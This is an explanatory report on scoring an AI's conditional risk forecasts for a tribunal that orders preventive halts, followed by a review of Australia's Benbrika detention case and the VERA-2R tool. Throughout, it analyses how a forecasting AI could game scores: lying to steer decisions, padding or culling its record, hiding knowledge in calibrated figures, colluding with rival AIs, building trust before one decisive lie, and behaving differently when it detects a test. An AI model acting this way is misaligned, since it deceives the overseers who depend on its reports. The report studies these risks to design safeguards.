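Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, because the tribunal can observe only what happens after the decision it makes. Suppose the AI correctly believes that a project has a 10% chance of causing harm if the tribunal refuses an order to halt it and a 2% chance if the tribunal grants the order. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the tribunal refuses, and the AI's expected Brier penalty on the 10% forecast is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the AI reports 60% instead of 10%, the tribunal grants the order. The false 60% forecast is then never scored, and the AI's expected penalty on the accurate 2% forecast is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02.

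An AI can improve its score by overstating risk, because a halted project is easier to predict. Even a perfectly accurate forecast has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event, and this is small when p is near 0 or 1. If halts also cut the risk of the 900 safe projects from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would score best by getting all 1,000 projects halted.

The bias can also work against caution. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of happening if the tribunal does nothing and a 40% chance if it freezes the suspects' accounts. A freeze would give the AI an expected penalty of 0.24, because the outcome would be so uncertain. If the AI instead claims that the chance is 95% either way, a tribunal that won't issue a useless order will refuse the freeze. The attack then probably happens, as predicted, and the AI's expected penalty is only 0.05.

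An expert whose forecast determines a decision can sometimes get a better score by lying. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker wants a certain result and takes whichever of two options seems more likely to produce it. One option has a 50% chance and the other 25%. An honest expert has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the expert claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both guarantee an honest forecast for the best option and ensure that the decision-maker chooses it.

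Each proposed solution drops one of the theorem's assumptions. The decision-maker can act partly at random, use a score that treats some outcomes as better than others, or consult more than one forecaster.

### Deciding partly at random

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proposes giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the forecaster's score by the chosen option's probability. It compares the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

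Suppose the tribunal follows its 15% rule nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. For the project with a 10% risk, an honest AI is refused with probability 0.9, and its penalty after a refusal is divided by 0.9. These cancel out, so the refusal figure contributes its full expected penalty of 0.09. The halt figure likewise contributes its full 0.02, for a total of 0.11. If the AI says 60%, a refusal becomes unlikely, but the penalty after one is multiplied by ten, and the total rises to 0.36. Getting the order no longer helps the AI, because both figures always count in full.

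This method sometimes requires the tribunal to do what it thinks is wrong. Random refusals to halt can also supply missing outcomes, but this method needs random halts too, because otherwise nobody would test the AI's halt figures for projects it calls safe. If the tribunal went against its own judgment in one case in ten, it would halt about 90 safe projects a year and let ten risky ones run. Restricting people the tribunal believes to be harmless, just to keep a forecaster honest, would be very hard to justify in law.

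The chance of acting against the rule can be tiny, but a tiny chance makes the scores erratic. If the tribunal refused only one risky request in a thousand, it would test the AI's forecast of what happens without a halt about once every ten years, and a single harm after an honest forecast of 20% would bring a penalty of 640. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that training an AI this way would require enormous amounts of data when the chances are small.

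### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to take the p(1 − p) part out of the score. The tribunal would collect at least two comparable cases that received the same decision and calculate:

(r − x)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1)

Here x is the stated probability, n is the number of cases and r is the share that ended in harm. The second term corrects for chance variation in r, so the expected penalty is the squared gap between the stated and true probabilities. An accurate forecast has an expected penalty of zero, however hard the event is to predict.

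If the AI gets a project with a 10% risk halted by reporting a 60% risk, it neither gains nor loses, because the false forecast is never tested. The formula also measures calibration but not discrimination.

### Paying the AI by results

The tribunal could instead score the AI on how well the decision turns out, so that the AI does best when the tribunal makes the right decision. Suppose the tribunal counts each harm as a loss of 1 and each halt as a loss of 0.13, and sets the AI's penalty equal to the total loss. Halting a project then has an expected loss of 0.15 (0.13 for the halt and 0.02 for the remaining risk), which is why the tribunal's threshold is 15%. If the AI exaggerates about the project with a 10% risk and gets it halted, its expected penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.15. If it plays down a 20% risk and the project continues, its expected penalty rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

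Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that every scoring rule that always rewards an honest recommendation roughly amounts to giving the expert shares in the decision-maker's success, possibly at a range of prices. They also conclude that when there are several experts, none should be able to profit if things go badly. A developer that wins larger contracts after every disaster would violate that condition, however carefully the court designed the score.

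The main drawback is that the AI has little reason to be accurate beyond what the decision requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how good its expected result is. For a risky project, the AI could put the risk without a halt at 16% or 99% and receive the same score. As with the threshold-specific score, the figure would support the right order but wouldn't show how dangerous the project was.

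A small accuracy bonus can restore some of this information. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a proper score for the branch taken is safe if the bonus is always smaller than the difference in value between the options. The bonus improves the figure for that branch only, and it fails in close cases. At a 14% risk, the right decision is better than the wrong one by only 0.01, while a halt would improve the AI's Brier score by 0.10. The score would need less than a tenth of the weight given to the decision's value, and exactly at the threshold no bonus would be small enough.

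The tribunal would also have to quantify the harm of restricting people. Hudson objects that decision-makers often can't specify their values that precisely, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what they value or their ability to report it honestly. A court might find quantifying this harm less strange than it sounds, since a 15% threshold already implies how much weight a needless halt gets. A system in which the AI's reward depended openly on that weight would be harder to defend.

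### Scoring rival AIs against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more AIs for conditional forecasts and scoring each one relative to the others:

AI's score = its own penalty − the average penalty of its rivals

These scores add up to zero. Suppose two AIs both say that a halt would leave a 2% risk. If one gets the project halted by exaggerating the risk of refusing a halt, the outcome becomes easier for both to predict. Their penalties fall by the same amount, so the exaggerator gains nothing.

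The decision-maker must also follow a suitable rule. In the main version, it believes the most favorable forecast it receives for each option. If one AI forecasts a 60% risk from a project after a refusal and the other correctly forecasts 10%, the tribunal uses the 10% and refuses. The first AI's expected penalty is then 0.25 higher than its rival's.

Hudson proves that under this arrangement, whenever no AI can do better by changing only its own report, the decision-maker chooses the best option and every AI is honest about that option. The AIs have no incentive to lie about the other options, though small lies about them may go unpunished. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

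A court that is supposed to prevent harm would be uncomfortable believing the more favorable forecast. If a project's true risk is 20% and one AI wrongly forecasts 5%, the court lets the project run. The mistaken AI does worse on average, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. Hudson concedes that a decision-maker may not want to discard half the information when forecasts conflict, and proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two AIs if the decision-maker's preferences are consistent in a standard sense.

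Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user chose actions based on the forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but less accurate about the actions overall, because they had learned to steer the user towards predictable ones. The user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions kept rising and the user did better. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it reduced steering faster than removing the reward for steering did.

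The simulation is very unlike a courtroom, and the theorem assumes that every AI knows the true probabilities. An AI that knows more than its rival may still want to steer the decision. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company uses a market to choose between investing in solar and wind power, and the market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The last forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert knows that the true chance for solar is one-third. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

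Shared errors are a bigger danger for the tribunal. If two AIs learned from the same inspection reports, both may assign a 60% risk to a safe project. The tribunal then halts the project, both AIs score zero, and neither has a rival that could raise its own score by pointing out the mistake. Zero-sum scores only compare the AIs with each other, so they can show which is better even when both are badly wrong.

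For the same reason, the score does not penalize collusion. Two AIs that both want halts can agree to exaggerate, and their combined score will be zero, as it would be if they were honest. Each could gain by breaking the agreement, which may deter rival companies' systems but is less likely to deter copies of one model. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paying AI systems for advice, lists correlated advisers and collusion among the problems its design leaves open.

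### When a score works as an incentive

All these results describe a forecaster that chooses its report to get the best expected score. A model that has only learned to match past outcomes may not do this. If its developer never trains it on the registry's scores, those scores measure its accuracy but don't influence its forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues identify training methods that give a model no incentive to influence outcomes, because they adjust the forecast to fit the outcomes while treating the outcomes as fixed. Under suitable conditions, repeating this training leads to a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people act on it. But if the AI gives a single number for a risky project, the tribunal's threshold leaves no fixed point. Suppose the developer retrains the AI every January on the previous year's results. In the first year it forecasts 20%, the tribunal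 halts the 100 risky projects, and two cause harm. The next version therefore forecasts 2%, so the tribunal halts nothing and 20 cause harm. The version after that forecasts 20% again. A conditional forecast avoids this cycle, provided the training data include comparable projects both with and without a halt.

Hudson lists several reasons why even a model trained this way may end up steering. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. It might behave differently once it detects that its forecasts now affect events, which they never did in its training data. Or competition might favor models that steer, even if nobody intended it.

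Selection is the most likely route for a prevention AI, because a court that keeps a scorecard gives developers a reason to compete on it. Suppose a developer has two versions and keeps the one with the better (lower) Brier score on the branch taken. The honest version gets the 100 risky projects halted and scores 0.0109. The other overstates the risk of refusing to halt each project and gets all 1,000 halted. If halts cut the safe projects' risk to 0.1% and this version's forecasts for halted projects are accurate, it scores 0.0029. The developer therefore keeps the alarmist version, even though neither version was trying to influence its score.

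Other systems may care about the decision itself. An AI trained to prevent harm might value winning an order more than any score. Della Penna gives a condition under which honesty still pays:

Reward for honesty > interest in the decision + 2 × sensitivity × influence on the grading

The reward for honesty is how much higher an AI scores by telling the truth than by telling its best lie when it can't affect the grading. Sensitivity is how much its score can change with the recorded outcome, and the last factor is how much its report can change that record. If a court multiplies the scores by ten, the reward for honesty grows tenfold while the AI's interest in the decision stays the same, so large enough scores can outweigh a limited desire to win. But sensitivity also grows tenfold, so larger scores can't make up for the AI's influence on the inspector. This is another reason for inspectors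 to rule on outcomes without seeing the AI's probability.

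## How an AI could manage its own record

An AI that cannot influence the tribunal's decisions may still be able to improve its record without forecasting any better, most simply by choosing what it forecasts.

### Padding the record

Suppose the tribunal's AI adds 9,000 bakeries to its list of 1,000 projects and correctly gives each a 0% chance of releasing a pathogen. Nearly every measure of its record improves:

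| Measure | Honest AI | Honest AI, padded | Overstating AI | Overstating AI, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0249 | 0.0025 | 0.0424 | 0.0042 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.0076 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Skill against the base rate | 11.5% | 13.9% | −50% | −46% |

The overstating AI gets a better Brier score and AUC with the bakeries than the honest AI gets without them. Replacing one annual forecast with 365 daily ones has a similar effect, because almost every day passes without a leak.

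An AI could also improve its score by leaving out hard cases. Even a perfect forecast of a 20% risk has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.0099 for a 1% risk. If the honest AI files nothing for half of the risky projects, its average penalty falls from 0.0249 to 0.0178. Two models declined to forecast in the backtest by Wang and colleagues, but nothing in that test suggests that they did so to protect a score.

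A registry that takes its list of cases from a licensing office prevents most of this. Where no such list exists, the tribunal can use a total instead of an average. For each case, it subtracts the AI's penalty from a baseline's penalty, then adds up the differences. Any sensible baseline also gives bakeries a 0% chance, so they add nothing to the total. The honest AI's total lead over the base rate is 3.25 and the overstating AI's is −14.19, with or without the bakeries.

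Using the total also removes the reward for leaving cases out. If an AI puts a project's risk at p and the base rate is b, its expected lead over the baseline on that project, by its own estimate, is (p − b)². This is never negative, so dropping a case can't raise the total it expects.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An AI that always states the base rate is calibrated, but it has to know the base rate, which may change. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as they like, whatever the weather does, as long as they can choose some forecasts at random.

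Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. It counts as calibrated if rain falls on at most half of the "25%" days and at least half of the "75%" days. The forecaster tracks two errors:

- The *excess* is how far the frequency of rain on "25%" days is above one-half, multiplied by the share of all days with that forecast.
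- The *deficit* is how far the frequency of rain on "75%" days is below one-half, multiplied by the share of all days with that forecast.

If there is no deficit, the forecaster says 75%. If there is a deficit but no excess, it says 25%. If there are both, it chooses at random:

Chance of saying 25% = deficit ÷ (deficit + excess)

If the excess is 0.03 and the deficit is 0.01, the forecaster says 25% a quarter of the time and 75% the rest of the time. Rain increases the excess if the forecaster said 25% and reduces the deficit if it said 75%. A dry day does the opposite. The excess is three times as large as the deficit, but the forecast that affects it is a third as likely, so the two effects cancel on average whether or not it rains. The old errors also shrink because they are spread over more days.

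The choice has to be random. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could make it rain after every "25%" forecast and keep it dry after every "75%" forecast.

### Why harder tests don't help much

Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test in a very broad class almost as reliably as a true expert. As Pomatto presents the theorem, it covers any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and nearly always passes the expert, whatever the truth is.

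The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew in advance how Nature would generate the outcomes, it could report that and pass as an expert would. A standard theorem in game theory then implies that, when the players can randomize, the forecaster does just as well without knowing this in advance.

An example adapted from Pomatto's slides shows that a forecaster can pass a test without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways, and treating them as coin flips gives each sequence of outcomes a probability of 1 in 1,024. The forecaster passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than that. It can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1 in 1,023. It then fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs, so it passes 99.9%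 of the time.

The margin is tiny, and an ignorant forecaster could not be sure of meeting a much larger one. Sandroni's theorem doesn't rule out a test that requires the larger margin, because a true expert fails that test if the events really are coin flips and an honest report only matches the coin-flip forecast. The tribunal can accept failing such an expert because it needs an AI that adds information beyond the base rate. An expert who correctly says that all 1,000 projects are equally risky doesn't help it choose which to halt. In the sequential test described earlier, an AI has at most a 5% chance of passing if harms strike projects at random at the base rate.

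*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the theorem to tests that can wait indefinitely but use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed so far. Shmaya proved a similar result for essentially every test of this kind that can be defined mathematically. A test can avoid this manipulation by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, including what it would forecast after events that may never happen.

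*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Pomatto explains the idea with swans. For any theory, the chance that the first n swans are white and a black one appears later shrinks towards zero as n grows. The tester finds an n for which that chance is below 1% under the forecaster's theory, and rejects the theory if the first n swans are white and a black one appears later. A true expert therefore fails less than 1% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who chooses at random from a list of theories is certain to fail if the first black swan appears late enough.

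Since a prevention AI is a program, an auditor could run copies of it on imagined histories to see what it would forecast. No human expert could supply a theory that complete. The swan test is still impractical, because the black swan may not appear until long after the tribunal needs a verdict.

Another option is to assume something about how the outcomes arise. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, worked out which assumptions let a tester tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones. The assumptions can't be too strong, however. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knew the outcomes came from a simple enough family of processes could learn the probabilities from the data and wouldn't need the expert.

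These theorems are less worrying for the tribunal than they may seem. Foster and Vohra's method relies on past errors, so it can't work if the AI has to file all 1,000 forecasts on the same morning. An AI with no information also can't stay calibrated while asking for halts. Any 100 projects it picks will cause about three harms, so if it gives them all 20%, a year without halts will show that the figure was too high. It can, however, pass the audit by giving every project about 2.9%, then give high figures once the tribunal trusts it.

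### Hiding knowledge in calibrated figures

An AI that knows the true risks can gain more from a calibration test than one that doesn't. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a decision-maker who checks only calibration. The expert can group high-risk cases with low-risk ones, report the group's average risk for each case, and still pass. For example, if the true chance of rain is always either 80% or 20%, a forecaster who mixes the two kinds of day and says 60% or 40% can still be calibrated.

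In the tribunal's case, an AI that wants more halts could report 15% for all 100 risky projects and 35 of the safe ones. In a year without halts, about 20 of those 135 projects would cause harm, or 15%, so the AI would be calibrated. Once the tribunal acts on these figures, it would halt the 35 safe projects along with the risky ones. An AI that wants fewer halts could add a 36th safe project and report 14.97% for the whole group, and the tribunal would halt none of the 136.

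The merging AI's skill is 8.2%, compared with 11.5% for the honest one. A tribunal that saw only the 8.2% could not know that a better score was possible.

### Comparison with an informed rival

Comparing a forecaster with a second one can reveal errors the first is hiding. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which groups cases by both forecasters' figures. If one forecaster gives 40% and the other gives 30% for every case in a group, the observed frequency can't match both.

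The merging AI gives each of the 35 safe projects a 15% chance of causing harm, while the honest AI gives each 1%. At 15%, about five of the projects would cause harm. The chance that none would is 0.3% at 15% and 70% at 1%, so one year without halts would usually be enough to show which AI to believe.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When such an expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a set of possible truths that is small in a technical sense. In this model, the forecasters announce their figures simultaneously, so the ignorant one can't copy the expert. To prevent copying, a registry would have to keep each AI's figures sealed until all the AIs had filed.

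*Comparative testing of experts*, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, compares forecasters differently, by the probability each one gave to the outcomes that actually occurred. In a typical year without halts, those outcomes would be about 190 times as probable under the honest AI's figures as under the merging AI's, and more than 20 trillion times as probable as under a forecast of 2.9% for every project. The paper shows that its test can identify the informed forecaster within a fixed time.

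Both methods need a rival that knows something the first AI doesn't know or is hiding. Like zero-sum scores, they can miss an error that both AIs share. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that two ignorant forecasters can almost never pass together, but it also fails some true experts.

### Calibeating

If no good rival exists, the tribunal can still use the AI's own record against it. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone, because anyone can achieve good calibration. The rest of the Brier score, which they call the *refinement score*, measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. (It equals base-rate uncertainty minus resolution.)

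*Calibeating* means beating a forecaster's Brier score by the full amount of its calibration error. An auditor can do this easily in hindsight by applying a correction map. Foster and Hart prove that it is also possible as the forecasts arrive. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of harm in earlier cases where the forecaster gave the same figure.

For example, if the overstating AI has forecast harm at 60% in 50 cases and 10 of them ended in harm, a clerk would read its next 60% as 20%. In the long run, the clerk's score would be about 0.0249, compared with 0.0424 for the AI. The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent designs to defeat the clerk. But the clerk needs outcomes to average, and there are none if the tribunal halts every project the AI puts at 60%.

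*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025, revised June 2026) examines whether these results hold for other proper scores. It covers every bounded proper score, which excludes the logarithmic score, but their earlier paper includes a separate version for that one. A forecaster with a small calibration error under the Brier score also has a small one under every bounded proper score. But calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating it under the others, because one set of forecasts can have better refinement than a second set under one score and worse under another. Foster and Hart's solution uses random choices and groups cases by both the original forecast and the corrected one.

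The clerk's simple average works for every proper score whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. It can fail for other bounded scores, such as the threshold-specific score, whose penalty jumps at 15%. A running average that hovers around 15% could keep falling on the wrong side of the threshold, so the tribunal shouldn't assume the guarantee covers its decisions.

### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

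Some calibration measures give an AI a better score for lying, even when it knows the exact probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which events come in sets of three. Suppose the events are laboratory inspections, and in each set the first laboratory has a 50% chance of failing, the second is certain to pass and the third is certain to fail.

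For each set of three laboratories, an honest AI gives failure probabilities of 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 sets, the number of failures among its 50% forecasts will differ from 50 by about four on average, by chance. A dishonest AI also says 50% about the first laboratory, but waits for that result before forecasting the others. If the first laboratory fails, the AI says 50% about the second, which it knows will pass. If the first passes, it says 50% about the third, which it knows will fail. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts therefore end in failure.

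| AI | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | about 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Dishonest | 0 | 0.167 |

The overstating AI could repair its record in a similar way. Only 20 of the 100 projects it puts at 60% cause harm. If it also finds 100 events certain to happen, such as minor spills at large laboratories, and gives each a 60% probability, then 120 of the 200 forecasts, or 60%, come true and the group looks perfectly calibrated.

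Haghtalab and colleagues found a large flaw of this kind in every existing measure they examined except proper scores. Proper scores never reward lying, but they penalize even perfect forecasts of uncertain events, so an average score alone doesn't show whether a court can take the AI's figures at face value.

Their alternative calculates calibration error on a random half of the cases and averages the result over all possible random choices. The AI can't precisely offset its past errors, because it doesn't know which of them will count in any given half. Honesty may still not give the best score, but the honest AI's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest error any strategy could achieve.

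Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that no measure that reliably separates good calibration from bad can completely remove the temptation to misreport if the AI sees outcomes between forecasts. Suppose ten events with even odds come before ten certain harms. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of the first ten happens, which would make ten honest forecasts of 50% look badly calibrated. The AI could then forecast 50% for the ten certain harms as well, so that half of the events it gave a 50% chance happen.

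Such opportunities are so rare that they hardly matter in a long record. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which the gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows. They ignore errors small enough to be chance and add a small Brier penalty. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) deals with forecasts made as a batch, for which exact truthfulness is possible. This is another reason for the registry to collect all 1,000 forecasts before any outcomes are known. Neither collecting forecasts this way nor using a calibration measure would stop an AI from lying to win an order.

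All of this work is mathematical. It shows what a forecaster could do, not what any AI system has done.

### Building credit and spending it

An AI could also forecast honestly for years so that the tribunal will believe one important lie. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend who shares the decision-maker's aims or an enemy who opposes them, and it can show that it is reliable only by its actions. An enemy therefore has a reason to give good advice at first, because the decision-maker will be more likely to believe it later. Sobel also describes when it pays to cash in a reputation. Roughly, an enemy should lie when:

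Gain from the lie > chance of exposure × value of future trust

A long record may not help the tribunal distinguish a friendly AI from a hostile one that is waiting for a chance to deceive it. If both would have reported honestly in the first 1,000 cases, those cases provide no evidence about which one the tribunal is dealing with. They do show that the AI can forecast accurately, but a hostile AI would also need that ability to build such a record.

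Suppose that, after 1,000 honest reports, the AI says "90%" about a project with a 1% risk. If the tribunal let the project run and saw the outcome, the AI's expected average score would rise only from about 0.0249 to 0.0257. Chance typically moves a year's score by about 0.0038 in either direction, nearly five times as much. But the tribunal halts the project and never sees the outcome, so the lie doesn't affect the AI's score for unrestricted projects.

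The tribunal therefore has to check the individual request. Before granting an order, it could have a second AI or an experienced inspector assess the same file, and investigate if the two estimates are as far apart as 90% and 1%. It could also limit the first halt to two weeks and require an inspection before extending it. Both measures raise the chance that a false estimate is exposed, which the average score barely affects.

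In Sobel's theory, the value of future trust in a long relationship can keep an adviser honest without a binding contract. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month may have little future trust to lose, so the tribunal should check its last requests especially carefully. No AI is publicly known to have built up a forecasting record in order to exploit it, and an AI would need lasting goals to plan that far ahead.

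### Recognizing a test

An audit is a good guide to an AI's forecasts in court only if the AI behaves the same way in both settings. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and outside evaluators reported that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. Some models wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and in some experiments models behaved better when they seemed to believe this. Good test results may overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

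A model may mention a possible test without changing its behavior, or notice a test without mentioning it. The reports also mostly concern conduct such as deception or rule-breaking. No model is publicly known to have given honest probabilities in an audit and exaggerated ones in real requests for restrictions.

The registry offers some protection because it scores the same forecasts that the tribunal acts on. If the tribunal relies on a backtest instead, an auditor can compare the AI's forecasts for past and current projects without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the AI assigns a threat probability of 15% or more to 100 of 1,000 past projects but to 200 of 1,000 current ones. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Either the current projects are more dangerous, or the AI forecasts differently when its forecast could lead the tribunal to halt a project.

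To test whether the AI answers differently when it is being audited, the auditor can submit some files twice to separate copies of the AI, once as an audit and once as pending cases. If the AI gives the same project 5% in the audit and 20% in the pending case, the project can't explain the difference. But an AI that lies about only one project in 1,000 would probably escape this check, because the auditor would have to pick that project's file to catch it.

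## How courts have admitted and weighed predictions of danger

An audit helps a court only if the court learns the result. For more than two years, Australia's Department of Home Affairs had a critical study of the tool government experts used to judge whether convicted terrorists would reoffend. During that time, a judge who didn't know about the study ordered a man whose sentence had ended to spend three more years in prison.

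### The Benbrika case

Division 105A of Australia's Criminal Code, added by Parliament in 2016, lets a court restrict people convicted of terrorism offences after they have served their sentences. *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (Naylor, 2024) sets out the tests. To make a continuing detention order, which keeps the person in prison, a judge must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the person poses an unacceptable risk of committing a serious terrorism offence, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. To make an extended supervision order, which lets the person live in the community under conditions, the judge needs to be satisfied of the risk only on the balance of probabilities.

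The "high degree of probability" refers to how sure the judge must be, not to how likely the offence is. A judge could be almost certain that someone poses a 5% risk and consider 5% unacceptable. The law gives no figure for an unacceptable risk, so even with a perfectly calibrated probability, the judge would still have to decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

The government's experts didn't state probabilities. They used the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, whose current version is VERA-2R. An assessor rates a person as low, moderate or high on 34 factors, such as grievances, contact with extremists and family support for non-violence, and notes 11 background indicators. The assessor then weighs them without a formula and gives an overall rating on the same scale.

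Abdul Nacer Benbrika had led a terrorist organisation, and his 15-year sentence was due to end on 5 November 2020. The Minister for Home Affairs applied to keep him in prison. Before the application, in May 2020, the minister's department had received *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, a study by Corner and Taylor of the Australian National University that it had commissioned in 2018. The department didn't disclose the study to Benbrika.

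His lawyers challenged VERA-2R without it. *In a Corner* (Theodora, 2024), a combative column in the legal gazette Justinian, reports that Justice Tinney rejected their argument that the tool was "not appropriate" for predicting offences. The judge made a three-year detention order on 24 December 2020. In February 2021, a majority of the High Court upheld Division 105A as a measure to protect the public. The majority noted safeguards including the government's duty to disclose information that counted against an order.

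Grant Donaldson learned of the study from a mention on Corner's webpage. He was then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws, and he used his legal powers to obtain the study in about September 2022. It became public that November. In December, Benbrika applied for a review of his detention, and in March 2023 the government asked for a supervision order instead of detention.

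Justice Hollingworth heard the case in June 2023 and released Benbrika under supervision that December. In her reasons, published in June 2024, she did not accept the government's claim that it had failed to disclose the study through "error and inadvertence", and she called the department's explanation "utterly disingenuous". Officials had understood how damaging the study could be, and one message showed the department asking for a rewrite more favorable to it. She concluded that the failure to disclose this and other expert reports was a serious interference with the administration of justice, though she made no findings of wrongdoing against individual officials.

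She still found that Benbrika posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others. The government's expert rated his overall risk "moderate-low" and his own expert called it "miniscule", but Benbrika accepted that the court could impose supervision, and the parties argued mostly about its length and conditions. The government wanted three years and got one, partly because the judge thought the government shouldn't benefit from its own concealment.

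### What the study found

*Peter Dutton referred to national security watchdog*, an Australian Associated Press story by Woods and Giannini, reported that Corner and Taylor's study had found the government's methods "no better than flipping a coin". That goes beyond what the study measured.

They reviewed the research behind VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar, which they considered poor. The manuals relied mainly on theory, second-hand citations and media articles. They then ran an experiment in which assessors rated written case descriptions. Predictive validity was poor for VERA-2R and good for Radar. Neither tool had acceptable *inter-rater reliability*, meaning assessors did not agree well enough about the same case.

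In their discussion of the research, Corner and Taylor argued that without a strong basis for choosing the factors, nobody could reasonably expect the tools to predict "with anything other than chance". This expectation covered both tools, including Radar, which did well in the experiment. They suspected that Radar did well partly because assessors relied on their own experience instead of the tool, and they warned that results would probably differ outside an experiment.

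One of their criticisms is that VERA-2R covered 14.2% of the more than 1,500 variables they found associated with radicalisation in the wider literature. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because a form with 1,500 questions would be unusable and only three themes were consistent across the studies: social networks, being male and being younger. The disagreement between assessors is more serious for a court, because the rating, and therefore the person's liberty, may depend on who fills in the form.

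The tools are meant to organise an expert's judgement, and their developers maintain that nobody can establish how well they predict terrorism. Corner and Taylor replied that researchers have established how well risk tools predict in other fields, but accepted that a tool with poor predictive validity can still help officials plan how to manage someone. That is a fair defence of using VERA-2R to choose supervision conditions or a counselling program, but it gives little support for using the tool to decide whether to keep someone in prison for what they might do.

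### A second test of VERA-2R

In 2024 the Australian Institute of Criminology published another test, Belton and Cherney's *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment to individuals*. Belton and Cherney separately used VERA-2R to rate the same 50 Australian extremists from a research database. Their overall ratings agreed well, with a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both had attended the same official training course and worked from the same files, so two assessors in different prisons might agree less.

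They then compared the ratings with whether each person had been violent, a category that included planning an attack:

| Rating | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 4 |
| Low or moderate | 16 | 9 |

Of the people rated high, 84% had been violent, only 10 percentage points above the 74% for the whole sample. The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% range from 0.455 to 0.805. Because that range is consistent with both a useless tool and a quite good one, the test neither confirms nor refutes the coin-flip claim.

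A "high" rating was about 1.8 times as common among violent people as among non-violent ones. If the same held for released prisoners with a 5% risk of a new attack, a high rating would raise the estimate to about 9%, and any other rating would lower it to about 3%. A court might reasonably change someone's reporting conditions because of a difference like that, but it would be weak support for another three years in prison.

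Even this result may make the tool look better than it is. The researchers rated people whose conduct was already known, so the ratings were not predictions. For 44 of the 50 people, they had court records such as sentencing transcripts, which tend to describe the crime. Two of the factors they rated were whether the person had identified a target and whether they had planned an attack. A test of prediction would rate prisoners before release and then wait to see whether they reoffend. Belton and Cherney point out that this would be hard, because terrorist reoffending is rare in Australia and there are no data on it.

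### What happened to the law

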